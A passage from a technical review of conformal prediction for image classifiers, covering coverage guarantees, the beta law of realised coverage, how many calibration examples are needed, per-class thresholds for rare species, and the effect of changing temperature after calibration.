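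On ImageNet, the extra deviation with vector scaling fell by about half when the calibration set grew from 6,000 to 10,000 images. It rose by more than 50% when the share of adjustable parameters went from 60% to 100%, because with more parameters, more settings can fit the calibration images by chance. So a user who tunes only a temperature or the RAPS penalty on the calibration set probably loses little coverage, but the proof above applies only if the tuning uses separate images.

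### What the proof does not need

The proof uses the classifier only through the score function s, so the guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or its probabilities are poorly calibrated. The upper bound limits only how often the sets contain the true label, not how large they are.

The proof also does not require us to know how the data are distributed. The probabilities in step 2 come from counting orders, so they are the same whether the scores cluster near 0 or spread evenly up to 1. This is why researchers call the method distribution-free.

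The guarantee also holds when n is small, because the counting argument is exact for any number of calibration examples. The n + 1 in the rank corrects for the small sample size.

### What the 90% is an average over

Marginal coverage averages over calibration sets as well as new inputs. In practice, the user draws one calibration set and applies its threshold to many new inputs, so coverage on those inputs can fall below 90% even when the 90% marginal guarantee holds.

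The 90% guarantee is an average over inputs, so it may not hold for a particular blurred photograph. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) distinguishes this marginal coverage from the stronger requirement that coverage reach the target for each input x separately. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that no method can usefully meet this requirement for continuously varying inputs without further assumptions about the data. Returning all the labels with probability 90% and an empty set otherwise gives every input 90% coverage, but the sets carry no information about the input.

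As with groups A and B in the earlier example, the prediction sets could omit the true label for every example of a rare class and still cover 90% of examples overall.

The threshold of 0.80 from the 19 images has a fixed long-run coverage, which could be, for example, 84% or 95%. The guarantee applies to the average coverage over the thresholds that different sets of 19 images would produce.

Because all new inputs share one threshold, whether one prediction set contains the true label is correlated with whether the others do, even when the examples are independent. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, derives the probability that the next set contains the true label, given whether the earlier sets did. With 19 calibration images and a 90% target, the probability for the second set is 19/21 (90.5%) if the first set contained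 the true label and 18/21 (85.7%) if it missed, because a miss is evidence that the threshold is too strict.

### What a random split shows

Researchers usually test a conformal method by shuffling a pool of labelled examples, then using some to set the threshold and the rest to measure coverage. The shuffle makes every order of the pool equally likely, which is the definition of exchangeability. The calibration and test examples are therefore exchangeable even if the pool mixes images from several hospitals or consists of frames from a single video. With a fixed score function and no ties, the average coverage over all splits is k/(n + 1).

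The ImageNet results in the previous section came from random splits of this kind, so their coverage, between 89.7% and 90.2% for every network and score, was bound to be close to 90%. The results are informative about the size of the sets, and the coverage figures are still useful for finding mistakes. Angelopoulos and Bates advise users to average the coverage over many splits and compare it with the value the theory predicts, since a mismatch probably means the code is wrong.

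Good coverage on a random split is not evidence that coverage will hold on future data, because a random split shuffles only examples already in the pool. If all the photographs date from one summer, every random split will give about 90% coverage, and so would a random split of winter photographs. Neither result measures coverage when a threshold calibrated on summer photographs is applied to winter ones.

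*Conformal Risk Sharing* (2026) tests its method on E-OBS, a record of European weather observations, using both chronological and random splits. It attributes a loss of coverage to climate drift. It uses the random splits to check the effects of small samples, not as evidence that the climate data are exchangeable. *Temporal Conformal Prediction (TCP)*, which deals with financial risk, similarly proves the guarantee for exchangeable data without assuming that its own market data are exchangeable.

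A split that follows the expected change, such as calibrating on older examples and testing on newer ones, is more informative. If the user can label some recent inputs, they can also test exchangeability with a permutation test. Suppose the user labels 100 recent inputs and finds that their average score differs from the calibration set's. The user then pools all the scores, shuffles them 999 times, and each time computes the difference in average score between a random group of 100 and the rest. If 4 of the 999 shuffles give a difference at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is (1 + 4)/(1 + 999), or 0.005. Exchangeable data would produce a p-value this low at most 0.5% of the time.

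A high p-value is much weaker evidence for exchangeability than a low one is against it. A test of averages can miss a change in the upper tail of the scores, where the threshold lies, and 100 examples may be too few to reveal a moderate shift.

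## Why 500 to 1,000 calibration points

Both numbers appear in Angelopoulos and Bates's introduction to conformal prediction. Their opening example sets aside "a moderate number (e.g., 500)" of labelled images, but only as an illustration. They later recommend about 1,000 points as sufficient for most purposes, because with a 90% target the realised coverage then typically lies between 88% and 92%.

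Realised coverage is the long-run coverage of the one threshold a user has computed, and the marginal guarantee applies only to its average over calibration sets. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) objects that this average describes someone who repeatedly recalibrates with fresh data, while in practice people calibrate once. The calibration set therefore has to be large enough that almost any draw of calibration data gives acceptable coverage. An exact formula gives the required size.

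### The law of realised coverage

Suppose the calibration scores are i.i.d. and never tie. Let F(t) be the share of all possible examples whose true label scores t or less. The threshold q̂ then has realised coverage F(q̂). The user does not know F, but the distribution of F(q̂) is the same for every F:

1. Replace each calibration score S_i by U_i = F(S_i), the share of all examples that score no higher. A random example has a 30% chance of being among the lowest-scoring 30%, and likewise for any other percentage, so U_i is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
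2. The replacement keeps the scores in order. The threshold is the kth smallest score, so realised coverage C is the kth smallest of n independent random numbers between 0 and 1.
3. The kth smallest number is at most t exactly when at least k of the n numbers are at most t. Each of them is at most t with probability t, so P(C ≤ t) is the probability of at least k successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability t.
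4. Differentiating this probability gives the density of C at t, which is proportional to t^(k−1) · (1 − t)^(n−k). The two factors correspond to the k − 1 numbers below t and the n − k numbers above it.

This density belongs to the beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. With l = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down, k equals n + 1 − l, so

C ~ Beta(n + 1 − l, l).

Its mean is k/(n + 1), the average coverage from the previous section. Its standard deviation, the typical distance from the mean, is

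√( k · l / ((n + 1)² (n + 2)) ) ≈ √( α(1 − α)/n ).

Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, work out the case of 30 calibration examples and a 90% target, where k = 28. Realised coverage is below 85% with probability 0.15, the chance that at least 28 of 30 uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 fall below 0.85. It is below 80% with probability 0.04.

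Vovk proved the law in the form of step 3 in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012). In *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022), Hulsman traces the underlying idea to a 1941 paper by the statistician Samuel Wilks. Wilks showed that the share of a population lying between two ranked observations of a sample has a distribution that depends only on the two ranks. Hulsman also proves that when scores tie, the chance of falling below any given coverage is at most what the beta law gives, so ties can only help coverage.

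Marques shows that exchangeable examples are enough. His proof adds new examples one at a time. If j of the first m new prediction sets contained the true label, the next one does so with probability (k + j)/(n + 1 + m). This rule gives the probabilities of 19/21 and 18/21 for the second set in the example with 19 images. Draws from an urn follow the same rule if the urn starts with k white balls and l black ones, and each drawn ball is returned with another of its colour. Early draws therefore change the odds for later ones. The long-run share of white draws, which corresponds to the share of sets that contain the true label, follows Beta(k, l).

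### The spread at 100, 500 and 1,000 points

The table applies the law to a 90% target. The third column gives the range of realised coverage for the middle 95% of calibration sets.

| Calibration examples | Standard deviation | Middle 95% of calibration sets | Chance of coverage below 88% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 points | 83.6% to 95.1% | 23% |
| 500 | 1.3 points | 87.3% to 92.5% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 88.1% to 91.8% | 2% |
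| 4,000 | 0.5 points | 89.1% to 90.9% | under 0.01% |

With 1,000 examples, between 96% and 97% of calibration sets give a realised coverage between 88% and 92%, which is what "typically" means in the rule of thumb. With 500 examples, about 87% do. Having only 500 labels is therefore not a serious problem, but it leaves a 7% chance that the prediction sets will miss the true label more than 12% of the time, instead of the intended 10%.

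The formula does not depend on the classifier. For coverage over all inputs together, a poor network needs no more calibration examples than a good one, and a network with 1,000 labels needs no more than one with ten. Coverage for each label separately requires calibration examples for each label.

Halving the standard deviation of coverage takes four times as much calibration data, because the standard deviation shrinks with the square root of n. The margin of error of an opinion poll shrinks the same way, because a poll also estimates a proportion from independent draws. Going from 100 to 1,000 examples reduces the standard deviation by 2 percentage points, while the next 3,000 reduce it by only half a point. This makes 1,000 a reasonable place to stop for a 90% target, although it is not a sharp threshold.

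Users who want a formula they can solve by hand sometimes use a cruder bound, which *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* also proves. With probability at least 1 − δ, the realised error rate is at most

α + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

This bound is valid but requires more calibration examples than necessary. With a 90% coverage target, it requires about 11,500 examples for 90% confidence that coverage is at least 89%, while the exact law requires about 1,500.

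### Choosing a size from a tolerance

The user can also choose an acceptable deviation from the target coverage and look up how many calibration examples it requires. Marques computed the smallest calibration set for which realised coverage lies within a chosen margin of the target with a chosen probability. The table gives some of his values, where "confidence" is the share of calibration sets whose coverage stays within the margin.

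| Target coverage | Confidence | Within 5 points | Within 1 point | Within 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 170 | 4,326 | 17,314 |
| 90% | 90% | 90 | 2,429 | 9,733 |
| 90% | 95% | 128 | 3,448 | 13,821 |
| 90% | 99% | 227 | 5,958 | 23,875 |
| 95% | 90% | 22 | 1,270 | 5,125 |

With 1,000 calibration examples and a 90% target, realised coverage is within about 1.6 percentage points of the target for 90% of calibration sets. Narrowing that margin to 1 point requires more than twice as many labelled examples, and narrowing it to half a point requires nearly 10,000.

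For a 90% target and 90% confidence, Angelopoulos and Bates give slightly larger sizes for the same three margins: 102, 2,491 and 9,812. Marques notes the difference without explaining it. The two sets of figures use different limits on the tails of the beta distribution, which has a longer tail towards low coverage. With 90 examples, 6.3% of calibration sets give less than 85% coverage and 3.6% give more than 95%. The total of 9.9% meets Marques's condition that at most 10% lie outside the margin. The figures of 102 and 2,491 match a stricter condition that allows at most 5% on each side, which 90 examples fail to meet because of the 6.3% below 85%. The larger figures are better for a user who worries mainly about low coverage, though they add only a dozen examples at the widest margin and about 60 to 80 at the others.

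A user who wants at least 90% realised coverage from nearly every calibration set can choose a higher rank instead of collecting more labels. With the usual rank of 901 out of 1,000, 48% of calibration sets have a realised coverage below 90%, because the guarantee is only for average coverage. By the binomial rule in Hulsman, rank 916 gives at least 90% realised coverage for 95% of calibration sets. Average coverage rises to 91.5%, so the prediction sets are somewhat larger. Statisticians call the result a tolerance region, and it requires i.i.d. examples.

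### Why the rule depends on the target

The figure of 1,000 belongs to a 90% target. Higher targets need more data, first of all to have a threshold at all. If the rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ exceeds n, every prediction set has to contain every label, so a usable threshold requires

n ≥ (1 − α)/α.

A finite threshold requires at least 9 calibration examples for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. At these minimum sizes, the threshold is the highest calibration score, so one unusual or mislabelled image can determine it.

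The error rate can be uncertain even when the calibration set is well above the minimum size. With 1,000 examples, realised coverage has a standard deviation of 0.31 points at a 99% target and 0.95 points at a 90% target. Although 0.31 points is smaller, it is about a third of the 1% error rate allowed at the 99% target, whereas 0.95 points is about a tenth of the 10% allowed at the 90% target.

| Target coverage | Smallest usable n | Standard deviation at n = 1,000 | As a share of the error rate | n needed for a share of 10% |
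|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 0.95 points | 9% | 900 |
| 95% | 19 | 0.69 points | 14% | 1,900 |
| 99% | 99 | 0.31 points | 31% | 9,900 |

With 1,000 calibration examples and a 99% coverage target, the realised error rate lies between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of calibration sets. Two teams that follow the same procedure with different calibration sets of this size could therefore get error rates that differ by a factor of two.

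The last column is 100 times the smallest usable n because the standard deviation, as a share of the error rate, is approximately √((1 − α)/(αn)), or √(smallest usable n / n). In effect, the precision depends on how many calibration scores lie above the threshold. With 1,000 examples, there are 99 such scores at a 90% target but only 9 at a 99% target, which is too few to locate the threshold precisely.

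In Marques's table, a margin of 1 percentage point requires 2,429 examples at 90% coverage and only 1,270 at 95%. The stricter target needs fewer examples for the same margin, but that margin is a tenth of the permitted errors at 90%, a fifth at 95% and all of them at 99%. Users usually choose a high target because errors have serious consequences, so they should probably set the margin as a share of α.

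### How a finite test set adds noise

The beta law describes coverage over an unlimited number of new inputs. Someone who measures coverage on m test examples sees a second source of variation, because even a threshold with a realised coverage of exactly 90% will not cover exactly 90% of a finite sample. The number of test examples covered is binomial, with a success probability that is itself drawn from the beta distribution. Statisticians call this combination the beta-binomial distribution. Its variance, the square of the standard deviation, is

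k · l · (n + m + 1) / ( m (n + 1)² (n + 2) ) ≈ α(1 − α) · (1/n + 1/m).

A small test set adds as much variance to measured coverage as a calibration set of the same size. With a 90% target and 1,000 calibration examples, the standard deviation of measured coverage is 3.1 points for 100 test examples, 1.3 for 1,000 and 1.0 for 10,000. If a team calibrates on 1,000 images, tests on another 1,000 and measures 88% coverage, the result is about 1.5 standard deviations below the target, which is not unusual.

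We cannot tell from a single measurement why coverage fell short. The threshold may cover 88% of new inputs, or it may cover 90% and the test sample was unusually hard. A larger test set would distinguish these cases, but it would not improve the threshold.

### Telling harmless fluctuation from a fault

To check an implementation, Angelopoulos and Bates advise repeating the random split many times and averaging the measured coverage. They compute the scores of the whole pool once and then shuffle only the scores, so thousands of repetitions take seconds. The standard deviation of the average is that of a single split divided by √R, where R is the number of splits. Reusing the same examples does no harm because coverage on a split depends only on how the ranks of the scores are divided between the calibration and validation sets, and each shuffle divides them again at random.

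With 1,000 calibration examples, 1,000 test examples and 100 splits, the average coverage should be 90.01%, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points. An average of 89.8% is within normal variation, but 89.0% is more than seven standard deviations too low and almost certainly comes from a mistake in the code.

The printed code for this check has a misplaced bracket, an error that running the check would reveal. The code should round (n + 1)(1 − α) up to a whole number and then divide by n, as the paper's other examples do, but it divides first and then rounds up. For n = 1,000, this turns 0.9009 into 1, so the threshold becomes the highest calibration score and average coverage is 99.9%.

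The check can miss smaller mistakes. Using rank 900 instead of 901 lowers coverage by 0.1 points, which is less than the standard deviation of mean coverage over 100 splits, and it takes about 1,600 splits to detect the error clearly. A tiny calibration set reveals it faster because one rank matters more. With 20 calibration examples and the same 1,000 test examples, the same mistake lowers coverage by almost 5 points. The standard deviation over 100 splits is then 0.6 points, so 100 splits are enough to detect the mistake.

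A spread of individual results that is too narrow is as suspicious as one that is too wide. *Multi-Granularity Conformal Prediction for Reliable Neural-Operator Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (2026) predicts the aerodynamic drag of cars and reports coverage over 500 random splits of 400 cases. With 200 calibration cases, the standard deviation was 2.96 points, and the formula gives 2.98 if the other 200 cases formed the test set. With 40 calibration cases, the reported standard deviation is 3.47 points, but the beta law gives 4.6 even for an unlimited test set. Chance cannot explain this gap over 500 splits, so either the procedure at that size was not the standard one or the figure is wrong.

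The check cannot detect, for example, that the pool consists of the network's own training images, because this contamination affects both parts of every split equally.

### Sizes in recent studies

Published calibration sets vary in size by a factor of several hundred, mostly because some fields have more labels available than others. In the 2025 ImageNet experiments described earlier, Wang and colleagues and Jang and Lee both calibrated on 20,000 images, which reduces the standard deviation of realised coverage to about 0.2 percentage points. Their results are therefore a poor guide to the coverage a user with 500 labels will get from a single calibration. Zeng and colleagues calibrated on 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, in line with the rule of thumb.

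Medical and engineering studies often have fewer than 500 calibration points. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (2025) predicts how the volumes of two brain structures change over time, and takes its calibration cases out of the training data. The study compared average coverage and band width for calibration shares from 1% to 30%, and settled on 20%, or 414 subjects. At that size, the beta law gives coverage a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points for a 90% target. For the 99% target the study also used, the standard deviation is about half the 1% error rate. The smallest share tested was about 21 subjects, but a 99% target requires at least 99.

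Average coverage is also a weak basis for choosing n, because it is close to the target even for small calibration sets. More calibration data narrows the spread of coverage around that average. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) warn that the marginal guarantee loses relevance when the calibration set is small, because the coverage of a single predictor is then often below the expected value. They propose a guarantee for the single predictor that converges to the standard one as the calibration set grows.

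In the brain-volume study, every subject used for calibration was one fewer for training. A pretrained classifier avoids this tradeoff because its weights are already fixed, so going from 500 to 1,000 calibration examples only requires labelling 500 more images.

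## Too few calibration points, overall and per class

In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues argue that when a hospital calibrates only once, a coverage guarantee that holds for calibration sets of any size can give doctors a false sense of safety.

### A single calibration on ten images

Kladny and colleagues tested the objection on NCT-CRC-HE-100K, a collection of microscope images of nine types of colon tissue, two of them associated with cancer. They trained a classifier on 10,000 images and divided the rest into two parts. From one part they drew many calibration sets of 10 to 200 images, and on the other they measured the realised coverage of each threshold, with a target of 90%. Average coverage exceeded the target at every size they plotted, as the theory requires. With 10 images, however,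 19% of the calibration sets gave coverage below 85%. This shortfall disappeared at 200 images.

The beta law predicts these figures without any images. With 10 examples, the threshold is the highest calibration score, so realised coverage is below 85% if all ten scores fall in the lowest 85% of the score distribution. The probability of this is 0.85^10, or 19.7%. The probability of coverage below 85% is still about 15% with the 30 examples in the earlier case from Ramos and colleagues, but with 200 examples it is 1.5%, too small to notice in a histogram.

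### Aiming higher

Choosing a higher rank answers the objection, because the one threshold in use then meets the target with high confidence. For 1,000 calibration examples and a 90% target, the binomial rule in the previous section gave rank 916 instead of 901. Rank 915 falls short of the target for 6.1% of calibration sets and rank 916 for 4.9%, so 916 is the smallest rank that keeps this risk to at most 5%.

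The table applies the rule to other sizes, with a 90% target and 95% confidence. The third column gives the risk with the usual rank.

| Calibration examples | Usual rank | Chance of coverage below 85% | Rank for 95% confidence | Average coverage at that rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 20% | none | – |
| 30 | 28 | 15% | 30 | 96.8% |
| 50 | 46 | 11% | 49 | 96.1% |
| 100 | 91 | 5.5% | 96 | 95.0% |
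| 200 | 181 | 1.5% | 188 | 93.5% |
| 1,000 | 901 | under 0.01% | 916 | 91.5% |

With fewer than 29 calibration examples, no finite threshold gives 95% confidence that coverage is at least 90%. With 28, even using the highest score as the threshold leaves a 5.2% chance (0.9^28) of covering less than 90% of new cases. A clinic with ten images can be 95% confident only that the highest score covers at least 74% of new cases, because 0.74^10 is about 5%.

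Kladny and colleagues seem too pessimistic in considering guarantees for a single calibration set useful only when the set is very large. With 100 examples, 95% confidence that coverage is at least 90% requires raising average coverage from 90% to 95%, which adds few labels for an accurate network. For ResNet-152 with the LAC score on ImageNet, Kasa and Taylor measured 1.8 labels per set at a 90% target, and Wang and colleagues measured 2.3 at 95%. Kladny and colleagues' objection is much stronger for calibration sets of a few dozen examples, where the threshold has to be the highest or second-highest score.

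Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues propose making this the standard procedure for small datasets. The user states a minimum acceptable coverage and a confidence level, and a numerical search over the beta distribution finds the rank, which agrees with the binomial rule. Their open-source software works with common conformal libraries. The user can also reverse the calculation to find the minimum coverage that an existing threshold supports at a given confidence level. For example, with 1,000 examples and rank 901, the user can be 95% confident that coverage is at least 88.4%.

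One equation in the paper sets the probability that coverage falls below the minimum equal to the confidence, when it should equal one minus the confidence. Implemented as written, it gives rank 885 instead of 916 for 1,000 examples, and about 95% of calibration sets would then give coverage below the minimum.

*Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) contains a similar rule for problems with two labels, called the Small-Sample Beta Correction. The rule can also account for a finite number of future inputs. The method then uses a separate labelled sample to measure how often the system commits to one label, how often it defers, and how often a committed answer is wrong. Two thresholds with similar coverage can differ widely in these rates, so a user who raises the rank should measure the rates again.

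### Coverage by group and by class

A threshold that reliably covers 90% of all inputs can still fail completely on one kind of input. In the earlier example, the prediction sets never contain the true label for group B, which is a tenth of the population. The unweighted average of the coverages of groups A and B is only 50%, which makes the failure visible. When the groups are classes, this average is called macro-coverage.

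A single LAC threshold is likely to under-cover a class that is rare and hard to recognise. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) reports this for the minority class in software that searches collections of molecules for promising drugs.

The standard fix is to compute a separate threshold for each class, using only that class's calibration examples. The user compares each candidate label's score with the threshold for that label, so the true class's threshold determines whether the true label enters the set. Within one class, the calibration examples and a new example are exchangeable, so the rank argument, applied within the class, guarantees 90% coverage for that class, however common or rare it is. In the drug-screening study, this restored the minority class's coverage.

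Group thresholds, such as one per hospital, work the same way, except that the user knows a new input's group in advance and needs only that group's threshold.

Both repairs divide the calibration set. If 1,000 examples are drawn from groups A and B in proportion to their sizes, and 100 come from B, B's realised coverage falls below 85% with probability 5.5%. B most needs its own threshold, but its threshold is less reliable than A's because it is based on fewer examples. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues see such small groups as the main use of their method, because an aircraft model, for example, may have plenty of data overall but little for any one region of the surface.

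Users also have to know which groups to check. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* describes a check that needs no predefined groups. The user records whether each test example's prediction set contained the true label, then trains a second classifier to predict this from the input. If coverage were 90% for every input, no classifier could do better than always predicting 90%. If the second classifier does better than this on examples it wasn't trained on, that is evidence that coverage varies, and the size of the improvement gives a cautious estimate of how much. In a simulated example, the estimated coverage differed from the target by 7.6 percentage points on average. The check works better than comparing predefined groups when the test set is small, though it still needs enough examples to train the second classifier.

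### What happened on PlantNet-300K

PlantNet-300K contains photographs of 1,081 plant species, about 80% of which account for only 11% of the images. In 2023 Kasa and Taylor calibrated on its 31,118 validation images and tested on another 31,118, with a coverage target of 90%. The table shows their results for ResNet-152. Macro-coverage is the average of the 1,081 species' coverages.

| Thresholds | Score | Overall coverage | Macro-coverage | Species below 90% | Average set size |
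|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for all species | LAC | 89.9% | 50.5% | 72% | 1.5 |
| One for all species | RAPS | 90.0% | 61.0% | 62% | 2.2 |
| One for all species | APS | 90.0% | 64.8% | 57% | 3.7 |
| One per species | LAC | 92.0% | 67.6% | 43% | 12.7 |
| One per species | RAPS | 97.8% | 80.2% | 25% | 25.1 |
| One per species | APS | 99.8% | 98.3% | 2% | 643.5 |

With one threshold, LAC met its coverage target overall but covered the average species only half the time. Separate thresholds reduced the share of species below target from 72% to 43% but made the prediction sets eight times as large. With APS, almost every species reached the target, but the sets contained 643 species, which makes them useless for identifying a plant.

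Kasa and Taylor attribute the remaining failures to having very few images per species for both calibration and testing. The shortage of test images alone explains part of the 43%. A species with three test images and a true coverage of exactly 90% has a 27% chance of at least one miss, and a single miss puts its measured coverage below target.

However, chance cannot explain the macro-coverage of 67.6%. Correct class thresholds cover each class at least 90% of the time on average, so the average over a thousand species should be close to 90% or above. Coverage was probably low because the code gave finite thresholds to species with fewer than nine calibration images. At a 90% target, those species need an infinite threshold, which puts their label in every set. With three images, a threshold at the highest score covers only 3/4 of new examples on average.

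*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) compares a single threshold with a separate threshold for each species, using a ResNet-50 and the LAC score. With a single threshold, the average prediction set held 1.57 species, and 421 of the 1,081 species had coverage of 50% or less. With separate thresholds, no species had coverage that low, but the average set held 780 species. Most of those species were probably included because they had fewer than nine calibration images and therefore an infinite threshold. The calibration set was smaller than the test set, and even in the test set 69% of the species have fewer than ten images.

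### The same shortage, class by class

A separate threshold for each class needs as many calibration examples from that class as a single threshold needs in total. The rule of thumb of 1,000 examples therefore becomes a million for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Using all 50,000 validation images gives 50 per class, and by the beta distribution of coverage, about 110 of the 1,000 classes would have realised coverage below 85%.

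Random sampling makes the shortage worse for rare classes. If a species appears in one photograph out of 10,000, it takes about 90,000 labelled photographs, on average, to get the nine examples that a finite threshold requires. Most users cannot collect that many, so researchers have looked for ways to set a rare class's threshold partly from other data.

Ding and colleagues divide the softmax probability of each label by its frequency in the training data, then apply a single threshold as usual. Suppose a common species makes up one image in 50 and gets a probability of 0.60, while a rare one makes up one in 10,000 and gets 0.02. The ratios are 30 and 200, so the rare species enters the set first. If the probabilities were exact, this rule would give the highest macro-coverage for any given average set size. On PlantNet-300K it reduced the number of species with coverage of 50% or less from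 421 to 180, while the average set grew from 1.57 to 2.57 species. The method keeps the 90% marginal guarantee because it changes only the score, but it does not guarantee coverage for any single species.

The same team also tried a weighted average of a species' own threshold and the shared one, replacing infinite thresholds with 1, the highest possible LAC score. With 99% of the weight on the species' own threshold, prediction sets averaged 7.6 species instead of 780. The remaining 1% matters this much because rare species score very close to 1. If the shared threshold is 0.9, a species without enough data gets a threshold of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.999. Its label then enters the set only when its softmax probability is at least 0.1%, instead of every time. The guaranteed marginal coverage falls to 80% for a 90% target, although measured coverage stayed close to 90%.

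**Pooling similar classes.** Clustered conformal prediction, from 2023, groups classes whose scores have similar distributions and computes one threshold per group. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) points out that classes with too few examples to place in any group go into a leftover group, which uses the threshold from the whole calibration set, so the rarest classes gain nothing from the grouping. *Cluster Frequency Conformal Prediction for Local Coverage* (2026) instead uses the labels of similar training examples to build each prediction set. It aims to improve coverage in practice, since exact guarantees for each class generally can't be achieved with so many classes.

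*Predicted Class Correction* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) uses a classifier's weights to set thresholds for classes with no calibration examples. Each class has its own row of weights in the final layer, and a class whose row lies close to many others is easy to confuse with them. For classes with enough data, the method measures how far each class's own threshold lies from the shared one and fits a regression that predicts this difference, mostly from the row's position and length. It then applies the regression to every class, shrinks the predicted corrections to about a tenth of their size, and recalibrates one shared constant to restore overall coverage. The shrinking is essential because coverage of the worst class was more than 50 percentage points lower with the full corrections.

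In a test on 300 ImageNet classes with their calibration examples deleted, the method raised the coverage of the worst of these classes by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 11.0) at the same average set size. An ideal correction, computed from the test labels, would have gained 14 points. Six of the eight existing methods in the comparison gained nothing. Grouping classes by the same properties of the weights gained 5.4 points, so the regression may add little.

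The gain may not carry over to truly rare classes. The network had trained on plenty of images of the 300 classes, which lacked only calibration examples. When Octadion and colleagues altered the rows of weights by as much as the rows of rare PlantNet species deviate, the gain became a loss of 1.4 points. The method also needs access to the final layer, so it can't be used with softmax outputs alone. Without calibration examples for a class, the only way to guarantee its coverage is to put its label in every set.

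Octadion and colleagues also found that small test sets can hide real improvements. On ImageNet, even the ideal correction showed no measurable gain in worst-class coverage with fewer than about 35 test examples per class. The median species in PlantNet-300K has three test examples, and only 98 of the 1,081 species have at least 75. On the 34 of those 98 species that the team had held out from calibration, the gain was 1.9 points. A report on whether a new method helps rare classes therefore means little without the number of test examples per class.

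### Full conformal prediction for image classifiers

Labels also run short when the user adapts a network to new data before calibrating it, because split conformal prediction has to divide the labelled examples between adaptation and calibration. Full conformal prediction, the method's original form, uses every labelled example for both, but requires a refit for each candidate label of each new image. The refit treats the new example exactly like the rest, so the scores stay exchangeable.

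Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026), in *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, make this practical for a network such as CLIP, in three steps:

1. They keep the network frozen and refit only a simple linear classifier on the features it extracts.
2. They replace the usual iterative training of that classifier with a formula that updates the previous fit when one example is added.
3. They first run a cheap conformal predictor on the frozen network with an error rate of 0.5%, and refit only for the labels that survive. The full procedure then uses an error rate of 9.5%, so the total is at most 10%.

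Iterative training would take about 500 seconds per ImageNet image, or 289 days for 50,000 images. The fast update reduces this to 0.33 seconds per image, and removing unlikely labels first reduces it to about 30 milliseconds, or 25 minutes for all 50,000. These times are for LAC on one data-centre GPU. APS takes about 220 milliseconds per image because it has to sort the labels for each refit.

The next table gives averages over 11 image datasets with a 90% coverage target, the LAC score and about 16 labelled images per class. The team repeated each experiment 50 times with different calibration sets. The fourth column shows the share of repetitions with coverage of at least 89.5%.

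| Method | Use of the labelled images | Average coverage | Coverage at least 89.5% | Mean set size | Median set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen CLIP | All for the threshold | 90.1% | 77.8% | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Split, adapted | Half to adapt, half for the threshold | 90.7% | 77.1% | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Full, all labels | All for both | 90.1% | 77.6% | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Full, unlikely labels removed first | All for both | 90.7% | 81.8% | 2.3 | 1.9 |

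Adapting the network halves the average set size, whichever method sets the threshold. The main advantage of full conformal prediction over the split method is steadier coverage. With the APS score on ten of the datasets, two standard deviations of coverage was 1.7 percentage points for the full method with label removal, 3.1 for the split method and 2.2 for frozen CLIP. The full method's sets were slightly larger on average than the split method's, at 3.3 labels against 3.0.

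A user whose frozen classifier already suits the data gains much less, because all the labels can go to the threshold anyway.

The fast update estimates one stabilising term from the calibration images alone, so it does not treat the new image exactly like the others. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu acknowledge that the formal coverage guarantee therefore no longer applies. At 16 images per class, though, the results were almost identical to those of an exact refit.

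With four images per class, average coverage on ten datasets was 88.2%, and only 27% of the repetitions reached 89.5%. An exact refit gave 88.3%, so the fast update did not cause the shortfall. An exact refit on exchangeable data cannot average below its target, so some other part of the experiment must depart from the theory. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu leave the cause to future work. For now, a user with only a few labels per class has better reason to trust a frozen classifier with one shared threshold and a raised rank.

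## Changes to the model or its settings after calibration

The coverage proof requires one fixed score function. That function includes everything between the input and the softmax output: the network's weights, the precision of its arithmetic, the temperature and, for a language model, the prompt. If any of these changes after calibration, the calibration and test scores come from different functions and are no longer exchangeable, even if the data stay the same.

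Coverage then equals the share of true labels whose new scores fall at or below the old threshold. Nothing keeps that share near 90%.

### A change of temperature

Suppose calibration at temperature 1 gave a LAC threshold of 0.80, so a label needs a probability of at least 0.20 to enter the set. For an input with the logits 2, 1 and 0, the set depends on the temperature in use:

| Temperature | Probabilities | Labels in the set |
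|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.45, 0.32, 0.23 | 3 |

If the second label is the true one, the set misses it at temperature 0.5, although the network ranks the labels exactly as before.

With only two labels, a label's probability depends only on the gap between its logit and the other label's. A probability of 0.20 at temperature 1 corresponds to a gap of −1.39. Temperature 0.5 doubles every gap, so a label now reaches the 0.20 cut-off only if its original gap was at least −0.69, which corresponds to a probability of 0.33 at temperature 1. Halving the temperature therefore has the same effect as raising the cut-off from 0.20 to 0.33.

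Computing a new threshold at the new temperature returns average coverage to the target. The user needs no new labels and only has to run the network again on the same calibration inputs. With two classes, this also restores the original prediction sets, because temperature does not change the order of the gaps. With more classes, the sets can differ.

### An audit of language models

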